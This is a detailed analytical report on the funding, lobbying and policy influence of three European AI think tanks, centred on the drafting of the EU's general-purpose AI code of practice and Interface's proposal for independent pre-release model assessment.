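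Even a budget figure from that register would need careful interpretation. Companies and trade associations report what they spend on lobbying, while non-commercial groups report their total operating budget, according to *Lobbyists*, Integrity Watch EU's database of registered lobby organisations. If CFG reported €7 million, for example, the sum would include its work on neurotechnology and climate, whereas the same figure from a technology company would cover only EU lobbying.

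The size of Pour Demain Europe's staff allows only a rough guess at its budget. In 2025 CFG spent about €110,000 on staff costs for each full-time position, or just over €200,000 including all other costs. At those rates, Pour Demain Europe's five people would cost between €0.5 million and €1 million a year. The true figure could be lower, since CFG runs large public events and has a sizeable management team. Pour Demain's plan in August 2026 to double its staff suggests that it had found more money or expected to.

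### What outsiders can check

The three groups differ most in whether they publish amounts for each donor:

| | Interface | CFG | Pour Demain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of donors | 27 for 2024; the two largest gifts for 2025 in the lobby register | Names or logos on its website and in its annual report | None known |
| Amount per donor | Yes, to the nearest €1,000 for 2024 | No, apart from the ACX grant | None known |
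| Purpose of each gift | Yes, by programme | In part | None known |
| Total income and spending | Yes | Yes | None known |
| Rule on company money | Donations capped at 5% of the budget | No "primary" funding | None known |

Interface's totals also need checking against its accounts, because one table puts its 2024 spending at €2,508,000 while the items below add up to €2,311,899, which matches the accounts. Readers can find such errors only because Interface publishes so much detail.

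### Whether donors set the agenda

A donor can influence a think tank without dictating its conclusions, by paying for work on one subject while another goes without staff, or by supporting people who already agree with it. If several groups rely on the same few foundations, officials may hear similar advice from each and mistake it for independent agreement. For groups working on advanced AI, the particular worry is that donors close to the AI safety movement push extreme future dangers ahead of present harms, such as discrimination by automated systems.

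The published accounts give this worry limited support. The ACX grant is the only documented amount CFG has received from that community. Interface's documented funding from it is mainly the €219,000 that Coefficient Giving gave in 2024, which Interface assigned to data, chips and core costs. Neither sum could sustain the organisation that received it. But CFG discloses almost no other amounts and Pour Demain's donors are unknown, so donors are harder to assess for the two groups whose AI work is closest to the safety movement. Pour Demain recruits from that community, but this is weak evidence of who funds it.

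CFG's larger dependence is on its founder. Schuurman heads the board and is also connected to Dreamery, one of CFG's first donors. He can influence CFG's direction through the board whether or not a grant has conditions. But the founders set up CFG because they were already worried about advanced technology, so it makes little sense to say that the money changed its views. The more practical question is whether staff could reach a conclusion that Schuurman disliked. CFG's policy plan commits it to being "cause-neutral and solution agnostic", but includes no procedure for such a disagreement.

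In its stricter written policy, Interface says that funders have no influence over its topics, methods, proposals or public positions. Its 2024 funding list offers some evidence for this. About 62% of the roughly €2 million listed from foundations was unrestricted money, which Interface could spend as it chose.

The claim about topics is harder to accept in full. The Carl Zeiss Stiftung's 2025 gift was for a study of AI talent, and Interface would probably have done less on that subject without it. Even if Interface suggested the study and then looked for a funder, the donor still chose which of Interface's ideas to pay for.

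Two of Interface's five largest donors in 2024, Mercator and Luminate, have people among its advisers. The advisers can regularly comment on Interface's work but do not run the organisation. The link with Mercator matters more now that the foundation provides over half of Interface's donations.

Company money raises a different problem because AI developers have a direct interest in the rules these groups discuss. Interface accepts no more than 5% of its total budget from any one company, which would have been about €116,000 in 2024. It does not use company money for individual projects, and it generally refuses support from companies that its work directly affects. In 2024 it received €25,000 for core costs from Siemens, a German industrial company.

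The same list includes €10,000 from HiSolutions, a German consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, for Interface's cybersecurity programme. The sum is small, but the gift comes close to what the policy is meant to prevent. Interface could argue that a whole programme is not an "individual project", and the word "generally" allows exceptions. Interface also earns fees for commissioned work, including €39,000 from Rhodium and €47,000 from GOPA, both consultancies, for its chip programme. Its page presents the 5% limit as a rule for donations, and it is unclear whether any limit applies to fees.

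None of the companies on Interface's 2024 list is a leading developer of general-purpose AI models. CFG's published rules would let it accept a minority gift from such a developer, though there is no evidence that it has done so.

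## How the groups take part in consultations, working groups and national politics

Pour Demain is the only one of the three groups with a documented link to the drafting of the code of practice. In April 2025 it was one of sixteen organisations and individuals that wrote to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen to object to the third draft. The letter appeared as the 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). The signatories described themselves as civil society participants in the code, each "engaged in detailed argument across the Code".

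This is good evidence that Pour Demain commented on the drafts. It probably also had someone in at least one working group, because participants contributed through those groups. The letter does not show which groups it joined or whom it sent. The most likely person is Jimmy Farrell, who led or co-led its EU AI policy work. He and Tekla Emborg of the Future of Life Institute wrote a guide to the code that covers the meetings in some detail. But Farrell and Emborg (2025) describe the process as outsiders might and do not mention whether Farrell attended.

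The evidence for Interface and CFG is weaker. Neither signed the letter, and no known document shows that their staff joined a working group. Interface did follow the process, since it published an analysis of the final code, *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), a week after the code came out. However, Soder and Prović could have written it from the public text.

CFG's policy plan lists its main activities of 2025, and the code is not among them. The list has only nine items for four fields of technology, so it may leave out smaller pieces of work. But the code was the year's most important event in EU rules for general-purpose AI, so CFG would probably have listed any major work on it.

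Other participants publicised their role. Partnership on AI and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) both named the working groups they had joined, three in CAIDP's case. *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, dates BEUC's involvement to September 2024. The silence of Interface and CFG is therefore weak evidence that they did not take part, though a public list of participants would be much better evidence.

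### Consultation responses

The Commission asked for written views on general-purpose AI at least three times: in 2024 on the future code, in spring 2025 on the guidelines about the scope of the rules, and in connection with the Digital Omnibus. None of the three groups is publicly known to have responded to any of these consultations.

The groups may still have taken part. The 2024 consultation, for example, was open to anyone for seven weeks, until 18 September, and the AI Office told respondents only that it might publish their answers. Some respondents published their own, including the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2024). The AI Office planned to use the answers for its template on training data as well as for the code.

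A think tank has less reason than a trade association to publish its consultation response, because it usually makes the same arguments in its own reports. The groups' reports are therefore a better guide to what they wanted, but publication does not prove that the responsible officials received a report during the consultation.

### Commenting on drafts and writing them

The thirteen chairs and vice-chairs wrote the code. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits them with developing it, "with input from over 1,000 stakeholders". Farrell and Emborg call the chairs the "pen holders". The chairs did not need the participants' agreement, and the participants did not vote. An organisation that claims to have "helped draft" the code will therefore usually mean it sent comments.

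None of the thirteen came from CFG, Interface or Pour Demain, but two worked at other small groups that study advanced AI. Daniel Privitera ran the KIRA Center, and Markus Anderljung was director of policy and research at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Some think tanks in this field therefore had a much more direct part in the text than any of the three groups.

Civil society organisations needed a presence in the EU and a legitimate interest in the code to take part. Pour Demain would probably not have qualified from Switzerland without its Brussels staff. According to Farrell and Emborg, each organisation could send one person to each working group, up to four people in total.

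After each draft, the chairs held online meetings where they answered questions and some participants gave short presentations. Few participants could speak, since giving two minutes to each member of a 250-person working group would take more than eight hours.

Most participants therefore had to rely on written comments, which for the first draft meant filling in a long online survey. ACT (2024), a trade association for app developers, published the answers it gave on 28 November 2024, two weeks after the draft came out. Respondents rated how far they agreed with each part, answered open questions on individual measures, and could upload supporting documents. Each organisation could submit only one set of answers, so its contact person had to combine the views of its representatives.

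Formally, this gave a team of five the same rights as a large trade association. But the AI Office paid neither the participants nor the chairs. Commenting on three drafts in five months is harder for a think tank whose grants are for other projects than for a company that already employs people to follow EU law.

The Commission hired a group of consultancies, including the French firm Wavestone, to support the chairs. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl were about to complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. They alleged that the consultancies had conflicts of interest. A conflict of interest would not show that the consultancies changed any particular rule, but with hundreds of submissions on each draft, the people who assist the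 chairs could affect which comments get attention.

### The model makers' better access

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which objected to the model makers' separate workshops, published an investigation with LobbyControl based on interviews and lobbying papers. The two groups concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules on advanced AI, as Euronews (2025) reported.

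Near the end of the drafting, on 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more serious allegation in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They alleged that a few leading American companies had held bilateral meetings and had seen the latest text when others had not. Extra meetings give a company more time to make its case, but exclusive access to the text is worse for everyone else, who may comment on wording that the chairs have already dropped.

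Paul Nemitz was a senior Commission official until 2025. Amin Oueslati worked at The Future Society, which had signed the April letter with Pour Demain, so he was also speaking for a side in the dispute. He co-wrote Interface's paper on independent assessment of AI models. An idea from Interface could have reached the chairs through a co-author like him without Interface taking part, though there is no record that this happened.

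The Commission's defence has some support in the law. Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office may invite model makers to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other experts "may support the process". The code is mainly addressed to the model makers, who also know most about how their models work. The chairs could also meet other participants who asked for a conversation. In its comments on the third draft, BEUC, which had no commercial interest in a weak code, welcomed the chairs' openness and constructive approach.

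These arguments support separate workshops more strongly than exclusive access to the text. A company can explain how its models work without seeing the latest wording before a consumer group does.

With the third draft, the European Commission (2025) also offered workshops to national governments' representatives in a steering group of the AI Board, but this gave outside groups little chance to reach the chairs through a ministry. Governments played a small part because the Board and its steering group began work only at the end of 2024, after the drafting had started, and few ministries could keep up with the pace.

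### Interface in Berlin

Interface has the best-documented dealings with a national government, thanks to the German lobby register, which covers lobbying of parliament and the federal government. Organisations must state who lobbies for them and how much they spend. They also list the laws or plans they want to influence, with a short description of their aims, and can attach the papers they sent, with dates and recipients. Interface first registered in March 2022.

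Interface's entry on the AI Act with the Bundestag, *EU-Gesetz zur künstlichen Intelligenz* (2025), was active from 30 June 2025 to 14 April 2026. In one sentence, Interface says it wants European AI legislation with binding rules and effective state oversight for general-purpose AI. The Act had been in force for eleven months when the entry began, so Interface was mostly defending what the law already contained. It attached no paper and named no recipients.

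The dates are weak evidence of when Interface worked on the AI Act. The entry is numbered consecutively with those for two cybersecurity laws and a reform of the law on the intelligence services, so Interface probably filed all four together during a routine update. It may have started working on the AI Act long before. The end date matches the date in the reference number of a paper on cyber defence, so Interface may only have been tidying up its list that day.

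While the entry was active, the EU was negotiating the Digital Omnibus, on which Germany had a vote in the Council. Interface would have had good reason to speak to German officials about it, but the entry is too general to show whether it did.

For 2025, Interface declared lobbying costs of between €30,001 and €40,000, less than 2% of its spending that year, and the equivalent of 0.30 full-time staff, shared among five named lobbyists. These figures cover every subject, including cybersecurity and surveillance. Lisa Soder and Ema Prović, who wrote its analysis of the code, are not among the five.

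The figure is low partly because writing reports, which is most of the work, does not count as lobbying. Interface explains in the Bundestag register that members of parliament, their staff and ministries ask to talk about its publications. Its researchers also speak at expert discussions and appear as witnesses before parliamentary committees. They approach officials themselves to learn what they need and take it into account in research.

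Interface's strongest connections in Berlin seem to be in cybersecurity. It belongs to the National Cyber Security Council, and it declares that Sven Herpig, one of its five lobbyists, did a placement at the Interior Ministry. Of the nine projects in its June 2026 entry, four are about cybersecurity and two about the intelligence services.

The other three concern AI at least in part, but none is about the duties of model makers:

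- In February 2026 Interface sent members of parliament and two ministries a paper on training workers for the digital and green economy, which it links to better monitoring of AI talent.
- In April it sent members of parliament and the digital ministry a paper on AI summaries in search engines, which it wants competition law to address because they threaten journalism's income.
- On 5 May it sent a 58-page paper on AI data centres to members of parliament, the Chancellery and four ministries.

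The last of these is much more specific than the entry on the AI Act. Interface wants the law to treat large clusters of AI chips as a separate category from ordinary data centres. Their operators would have to meet minimum energy efficiency standards, reduce consumption when the grid needs it, and disclose how much of their computing capacity they use. Interface also wants regulators to check a cluster's effect on the grid before approving it. Because the entry gives this detail, along with a date and a list of recipients, readers can later compare the proposal with any German law that follows.

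### Pour Demain in Switzerland

Pour Demain's contacts with Swiss authorities are much harder to trace. Its early papers addressed Swiss policy, but the clearest record of its political activity in Switzerland is a list of demands on AI from November 2023. Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), a Swiss digital rights group, published the list with Pour Demain, AlgorithmWatch CH, CH++ and opendata.ch. Among other things, the groups wanted Switzerland to invest in research on making AI explainable, trustworthy and environmentally sustainable.

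The demands reflect the interests of Pour Demain's Swiss allies, which work mostly on digital rights, open data and the use of automated decisions, whereas Pour Demain recruits from the AI safety community. The April 2025 letter had a similarly broad alliance behind it, including children's rights advocates and a European writers' organisation. Such alliances can give a five-person group more influence, but they make its own contribution harder to identify.

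The Swiss government has since chosen a different path from the EU. It wants to adopt the Council of Europe's AI convention, an international treaty, and change Swiss law sector by sector where necessary. It would limit general rules to central areas that affect fundamental rights, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government wants to adopt Council of Europe AI conventions*. The business federation economiesuisse, which supports a light approach, notes that the government plans to put a bill out for consultation by the end of 2026.

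That consultation would be an obvious occasion for Pour Demain to submit a formal opinion under its own name. There is no public record yet of such a submission, or of meetings about AI between its staff and Swiss ministers or officials.

### CFG's briefings in national capitals

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) lists "high-level briefings" in 2025 with officials in Italy, France, Finland, Denmark, Belgium, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, as well as meetings with the European Commission. These were about solar radiation modification, the planet-cooling proposals covered by CFG's Climate Interventions programme, so they are not evidence of lobbying on AI.

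On AI, CFG says it spoke directly to policymakers "at political and technical levels" about its proposal for a "CERN for AI", and organised public events and private technical ones. It gives no names, dates or number of meetings. It also reports more than 650 guests at its 2025 Brussels events and receptions, but these covered all its subjects, not only AI. CFG probably had more contact with EU officials about AI than is documented for Interface or Pour Demain, although it was promoting a new institution more than rules for model makers.

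### Four questions for judging influence

A group can take part in a process without changing its result, so a first check is whether its proposal came before the change. On 12 March 2025, a day after the third draft, Euronews (2025) quoted Elias Papadopoulos of the lobby group DOT Europe, who complained that mandatory third-party risk assessment "unfortunately remains in the new draft", which means it was already in an earlier one. Interface published its paper on independent assessment on 20 March. The paper may have helped to keep the requirement or improve its wording, but it cannot have been the reason the chairs introduced it. Interface could have made the same case privately before then, so the dates don't rule out earlier influence by the group.

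To tell whether the text moved towards a proposal, a reader has to compare the drafts before and after it, because a match with the final text may have existed from the start. The text did move towards what the April letter proposed. The signatories wanted fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images moved from the third draft's lower tier of risks into the main list, and the final text has no lower tier. Coincidence is much less likely when a match is specific, such as when a group proposes an unusual procedure or an exact number and the same thing appears in the next draft.

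Sixteen organisations and individuals signed the April letter, and some of the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act for Parliament and the Council had already written to Virkkunen with similar concerns in March. The chairs had strong reasons to listen to those negotiators. Pour Demain may have helped, but the result would probably have been the same without its signature.

Finally, a citation in an official text shows that officials knew of a group's work, but not that it persuaded them, because they sometimes cite a report to support a decision they have already made. The code is little help here, since the Commission thanks the participants only as a body. The chairs also signed confidentiality declarations that prevent them from describing the drafting in detail until July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees. Commission strategies and studies are more useful because their footnotes often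 name sources. CFG claims that EU strategies have cited its AI team's research, and anyone can check this.

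## Interface's case for independent assessment of AI models

Interface published its clearest proposal on the code of practice on 20 March 2025, nine days after the third draft appeared and ten days before comments were due. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued that the code should require companies to let outsiders assess their models before release. They wrote that this was probably the most disputed measure in the draft.

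Lisa Soder was then acting head of Interface's work on technical AI governance. She and Oueslati use "third-party assessment" to mean an independent review of how a company manages risk and a series of tests, or "evaluations", in which assessors usually try to get harmful or unwanted output from the model. The final code requires independent testing but not an independent review of risk management.

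### Why Interface distrusts companies' own tests

Soder and Oueslati first argue that a company that has spent heavily on a model wants to release it, and that employees who find a serious problem have to report it to the people who pay them. They cite Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as companies where the profit motive and internal conflicts of interest undermined safety checks.

Interface argues that the problem is worse for general-purpose models because testers have so much freedom to choose their method. For example, if a company tests whether its model can help someone break into a computer network, the result depends on which tools the testers give the model, how many attempts they allow and how carefully they phrase their requests. A team that stops early will make the model look safer without lying. The final code calls this "under-elicitation" and requires testers to minimise the risk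 of it.

Two of the three scandals, Enron and Wirecard, are awkward examples because both companies had outside auditors, Arthur Andersen and EY, who approved their accounts for years. An outsider can fail too when the company chooses and pays them. Boeing fits the argument better, since the American aviation regulator had let Boeing's own employees do part of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Interface wanted the AI Office to accredit and oversee assessors, which would reduce the risk of them being too compliant, but companies would presumably still choose and pay the assessors.

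Soder and Oueslati's other main argument is consistency with the rest of EU law. They ask how AI models can be exempt from outside checks when syringes and boilers are not. Their closest parallel is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. As in AI, the technology is sensitive, a few companies dominate the industry, and experienced auditors were scarce when the law took effect.

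Interface overstates its case in claiming that the EU requires external assessment in all safety-critical industries. Makers of many low-risk medical devices declare their own compliance, and the AI Act lets makers of most high-risk AI systems do the same. The comparison with platforms is stronger because it involves similar companies and a similar shortage of assessors.

### Who would assess which models

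Soder and Oueslati wanted outside assessment to be the default. A company could release a model without it only if it had searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor. They describe general-purpose models as the most powerful ones, although the AI Act uses the term much more widely. In practice, their proposal covered models with systemic risk, since the code's safety rules apply only to those.

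The assessment would take place before release, when a company can still change the model or hold it back. Most assessors would be organisations that the AI Office had accredited for competence, independence and integrity. Interface wanted the AI Office and national governments to use grants and competitions to help new assessors get started. It also suggested that governments expand their own testing capacity, as France and the United Kingdom had done with their AI security institutes.

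Soder and Oueslati write that companies should feel confident about sharing information and that assessors should protect commercially sensitive details, but they do not list what a company must give assessors access to. Outside evaluators often get only limited access to the models they test, which makes their results less reliable. If a tester can use only the public version of a chatbot and it refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or has learned to refuse.

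### The benefit to smaller companies

Soder and Oueslati also expect outside assessment to help European business. They doubt that Europe will compete by spending hundreds of billions on the largest models, and think its advantage lies in building useful products on models made by others. Small companies that do this take a legal and reputational risk if no independent assessor has checked the model. A large car manufacturer can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up has to accept whatever terms a big technology company offers.

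The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research group that studies data and AI, made a similar comparison in its response to the third draft. Regulators set safety standards for a car engine so that they do not have to certify it again in every vehicle that uses it. Similarly, one thorough assessment of a model could replace many weaker checks by companies that cannot see how the model works.

A duty to assess models is not enough to support this argument. A start-up benefits only if it can read the results, and under the third draft a company's report on its model went to the AI Office. The tests also focus on dangers such as weapons and large-scale cyberattacks, while a start-up building a tool for accountants mainly wants to know how often the model gets figures wrong. Outside assessment could still reassure customers, but it would answer few of their everyday questions.

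### Objections to the proposal

Many critics doubted that there were enough qualified assessors. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German lobby register, listed the shortage among its objections and proposed that the code encourage outside assessment without requiring it. Interface replied that a firm requirement would lead to more assessors, because new organisations would know that they had customers, and that the four-week rule would protect companies in the meantime.

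The reply is reasonable, but a market can grow quickly without producing good work. Soder and Oueslati cite an estimate that the global market for AI assurance will be worth $276 billion a year by 2030. That estimate covers a much broader industry, so it is little help in judging how many teams could test an advanced model for biological or cyber risks. Accreditation would matter most in the early years, when companies might otherwise hire whoever was available.

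Concerns about trade secrets and security are harder to dismiss, because a thorough test may require access to a version of the model without its usual safeguards. Interface argued that accreditation and supervision by the AI Office would protect confidential material. It also pointed to the DSA, which already requires platforms to show sensitive systems to auditors. But a stolen AI model could do more damage than a leaked account of how a platform ranks posts, so the comparison answers the concern about trade secrets better than the one about security.

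Industry bodies also called the third draft's external risk assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Soder and Oueslati answered that the cost is minimal for companies that spend millions or billions on training, though they give no price for an assessment. They also argued that smaller model makers cannot afford to employ cybersecurity experts, social scientists and disinformation specialists, and so would gain most from a larger market for assessments.

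They do not directly address delay, which may matter more to a large company than the fee. Under the final code, at least 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations, and a public call of the same length is one way to find an evaluator. A company that began its search only after finishing the model could therefore wait eight weeks. It can avoid most of this delay by searching earlier, as it is expected to do under the code.

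The most serious objection is legal. Article 55 of the AI Act requires makers to evaluate their models but does not say that outsiders must do it. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions internal or independent external testing "as appropriate", which critics read as leaving the choice to the company. The DSA weakens Interface's position because legislators wrote the yearly audit into that law and could have written one into the AI Act.

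Soder and Oueslati do not answer this point, but there are two replies. First, signing the code is voluntary, and a company that thinks outside assessment goes beyond the Act can try to show compliance another way. Second, Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, and leading developers had already begun to use outside evaluators and had voluntarily committed to doing so. A company that relies only on its own staff may therefore fall behind accepted practice. Whether this justifies a general duty is a matter of interpretation, and the chairs decided that it did.

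### How the rule changed between drafts

Independent assessment was in the code from the first draft of November 2024. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, that draft would have required signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties. Interface was therefore defending an existing rule and trying to make it stricter.

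By March 2025 the rule had become a separate commitment, one of the sixteen for makers of models with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories would obtain independent assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, before releasing a model, unless it "can be deemed sufficiently safe". A company that had found no assessor despite its best efforts would have to explain this in its report to the AI Office. After release, signatories would also have to help outsiders carry out exploratory assessments.

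The final rule is in Appendix 3.5 of the safety and security chapter, part of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The main differences are:

| | Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Interface's proposal, 20 March | Final chapter, 10 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' task | Assess systemic risk, including by testing the model | Review the company's risk management and test the model | Test the model |
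| Timing | Before release, with exploratory assessments afterwards | Before release | Before release, and during any later full risk assessment |
| Exemption for safe models | Yes, if the model can be deemed sufficiently safe | None | Yes, if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model |
| Exemption when no assessor is available | Yes, after best efforts to find one | Yes, after a four-week search | Yes, after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days |

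Moving the rule from a separate commitment to an appendix made it less prominent, but it still binds signatories because the appendix sets out how they must carry out the evaluations the chapter requires. The change from "assessments" to "evaluations" matters more. Testing can show that a model gives useful help to someone planning a cyberattack, while a review of the company's risk management can also examine whether its limits are sensible and whether managers would really delay a release. Torchio and Goodger describe the final rule as covering both kinds of work, but Appendix 3.5 mentions only model evaluations.

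The final chapter is much more precise than Interface's proposal about access. Depending on the risk and the test, evaluators may need several things that ordinary users never see:

- the model's "activations", the numbers it computes internally while handling a request
- its "gradients", which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output
- its raw scores for each possible next word
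- its written reasoning, or "chain of thought"
- a version with the fewest safeguards, such as one trained to help with any request

Companies must also give outside evaluators enough time, information, computing power and engineering support. They may not store or analyse what happens during the tests without the evaluators' express permission, because a company that knew the questions could train its model to answer them well in later tests. Evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, suitable security procedures and an agreement to protect confidential information.

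### What Interface gained and lost

The final chapter kept Interface's highest priority, a duty to use outside assessors before release unless an exemption applies. Its 20 business days for seeking assessors also match Interface's four weeks, but this would point to influence only if the number was absent from the third draft's detailed rules and from other participants' comments. The draft already included an exemption for an unsuccessful search, so Interface did not introduce it. Interface would have made four weeks the test of a proper search, while the chapter gives 20 business days only as an example.

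The chapter adds a safeguard that Interface had not proposed. A company that finds no evaluator must account for the resulting uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. It could still release the model, but the lack of outside testing should count against release.

Interface did not get the exemption for safe models removed, and the code's appendix does not include the accreditation scheme it proposed. Companies choose their own evaluators from those who meet the general criteria. The third draft had at least mentioned assessors "recognised by the AI Office". Smaller companies can ask the Office for support, but this is much less than the network of approved evaluators that Interface wanted. The Office could still create such a network, since its power to do so does not depend on the code.

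Soder seemed to regard the result as limited. In July 2025 she and Prović wrote that the chapter requires external evaluations "under specific circumstances". This understates the final text, which requires outside evaluation by default and allows exceptions, but companies may use the exceptions often enough to make the description accurate.

Several organisations took a similar position. The Ada Lovelace Institute had welcomed changes in the third draft that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment. Partnership on AI welcomed the final requirement for some models, arguing that outsiders bring a wider range of expertise and make the results more credible. The human rights group WITNESS said the text lacked a more robust requirement, but praised the code for requiring independent tests and audits. Interface's own contribution was probably small, because so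 many groups wanted the same thing and the rule predated its paper.

### When a new model resembles an old one

If a company released a model in January 2026 after outside evaluators had tested it for all the main risks, and wanted to release a cheaper version in June, the final code would not automatically require new outside tests. It could require them for some risks and not others.

The company first needs a "safe reference model". The January model qualifies if the company completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent its report to the AI Office, and there is no other good reason to doubt the model's safety. The company must also know enough about how the model works. The code treats this condition as met if the company built the model.

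It then compares the June model with the January one for each systemic risk. For biological weapons, for example, it must meet three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could contribute to such an attack.
- The new model scores no higher on up-to-date, lightweight tests, apart from negligible differences and small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
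- No known difference in its design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards could be expected to raise the risk materially.

If the June model meets all of them, the company needs no outside evaluator for biological weapons. But if the company has also improved the model's programming ability, and the model is now much better at finding security flaws, it fails the comparison for cyberattacks. The company must then appoint an outside evaluator for that risk or show that it searched properly and found nobody.

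The exemption has a gap, because a company could compare a new model with an older one that only its own staff had tested. Any model on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 can serve as the reference model if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

Small improvements could also add up if each new model became the reference for the next. The code probably does not allow this, because a reference model released after July 2025 must have undergone the full risk assessment and an exempt model has undergone only part of it, but the wording leaves some room for argument. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or carry out the assessment work it skipped.

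The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares eight AI developers' use of outside testers, summarises the exemption as covering models "already proven comparably safe". The exemption is less strict than this suggests, because the company makes the comparison, although the AI Office can question it. Torchio and Goodger accept that the exemption may cause concern but expect competition to limit its use, since companies want each new model to be visibly better than the last. Competition is likely to have this effect on flagship models, but cheaper versions and minor updates can qualify more easily and will probably account for most exemptions.

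### Explaining the code and its enforcement

A week after the final code came out, Soder and Prović explained it for a wider audience. They expect most companies to follow the voluntary code because those that choose another route may face closer scrutiny. They also point out that the code shows how the Commission is likely to interpret the Act.

They find little new in the code's basic ideas. Companies and governments had already endorsed risk management, model testing and outside scrutiny at the AI summit in Seoul and through the G7's Hiroshima Process. The EU added deadlines, templates and the possibility of fines. The two authors consider the drafting process better than traditional standard-setting, where participation fees can keep smaller groups out, but warn that consultation can become a token exercise.

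Soder and Prović's main criticism is of the scope of the strictest rules. The chairs had written these rules for 5 to 15 companies, but about 33 models already exceeded the Act's threshold for computing power. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a single company may have several models. The worry about growth in the number of models is still sound. The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, in a statement that accompanies the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

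On enforcement, the brief recommends that the AI Office hire more technical experts, resist pressure from the American government and update the code regularly. The chairs who drafted the code had already called for more staff, a clearer scope and regular updates when it came out a week earlier. Both they and Interface pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute as a model for recruitment.

Prović was a policy officer at the AI Office when she co-wrote the brief. Her position gave Interface a close view of the office but makes the brief less useful as an independent judgement of it. The brief discloses her job, says the views are the authors' own and notes that the Commission may review its staff's publications for accuracy and sensitive information. Her role also documents a connection between Interface and the office that ran the drafting, although it does not show that Interface influenced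 the drafted text.

### Expertise, skilled workers and computing power

The concern about expertise in government predates the code. In July 2024, Soder presented a position paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, arguing for more technical research and expertise in AI governance. Interface lists the paper among its publications. The case for outside assessors also depends on expertise, since officials and evaluators cannot check a company's claims without understanding its tests.

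Interface has also studied whether Europe has enough skilled people. On 9 April 2025, the day the Commission released its AI Continent Action Plan, Siddhi Pal published a response to the plan's workforce proposals. A data brief of 2 September 2026, *Germany's AI Divide*, looks at how start-ups and established industry compete for talent, the same field as the study of AI workers that the Carl Zeiss Stiftung funded in 2025. The proposals in Interface's May 2026 paper on large clusters of AI chips would bind data centre operators, and would bind makers of AI models only if they run their own data centres.

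Two Interface publications from 2026 relate more closely to the enforcement of the AI Act. In August it published a framework for teaching employees about AI, intended to inform companies' plans under the Act. On 1 October it published a policy brief subtitled *The Case of ChatGPT under the DSA and the AI Act*. The same product can fall under both laws, which deal with different risks. None of the titles on Interface's home page in November mentioned the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models or the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the page shows only recent highlights.

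Soder's most relevant work on enforcement that year appeared elsewhere, in a paper with 17 authors from an Oxford research group. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) examines the phrase "state of the art", which recurs throughout the code's safety chapter. The code defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology, a level beyond best practice. A company must meet that level when it tests a model, for example, so the AI Office needs to know what the level is before it can call a test inadequate. Soder's co-authors included Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain and Marta Ziosi, who had helped write the code as a vice-chair for the safety chapter. They were working on how to apply the code less than ten months after its final version came out.

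## Pour Demain's proposals and explanations of the general-purpose AI rules

Pour Demain has published less than Interface on general-purpose models, and its publications are harder to find. According to his Tech Policy Press page, Jimmy Farrell has been working on recommendations to the EU about such models, but few are easy to trace under his name or the group's. The group's main pieces on the EU's rules are an introduction to the code of practice, a report on the AI Office's staffing and the two joint letters of April 2025 and November 2026. Its Swiss papers, most of them older, are better documented.

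### The introduction to the code

Farrell and Emborg (2024) published the first version of *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* on 3 July 2024, several weeks before the AI Office invited people to help draft the code. The current version dates from 14 August 2025, five weeks after the final code came out.

The Future of Life Institute, Emborg's employer, hosts their introduction on its AI Act website. The institute says the site's newsletter has more than 50,000 subscribers. It doesn't say how many people have read the introduction, but a five-person group could hardly reach that many people through its own channels.

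The final code has 12 commitments, down from 18 in the third draft: one on transparency, one on copyright and ten on safety and security. Under the transparency chapter, a company fills in a standard form on its model's training data, computing power and energy use, and keeps it for at least ten years. Under the copyright chapter, its data-collecting programs must respect robots.txt, a file in which website owners state what such programs may not take. The company must also give copyright holders a contact for complaints.

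Farrell and Emborg are most useful on who has to comply, which the Commission explained in separate guidelines. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. They repeat the Commission's example of a model trained with more than 10^24 operations only to sharpen images, which is not general-purpose because it does one narrow job, even though its training exceeds the threshold.

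A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a "provider" with its own duties if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^24 operations, for example, the threshold is 10^24 operations. Most companies that fine-tune a model on their own documents use far less than that.

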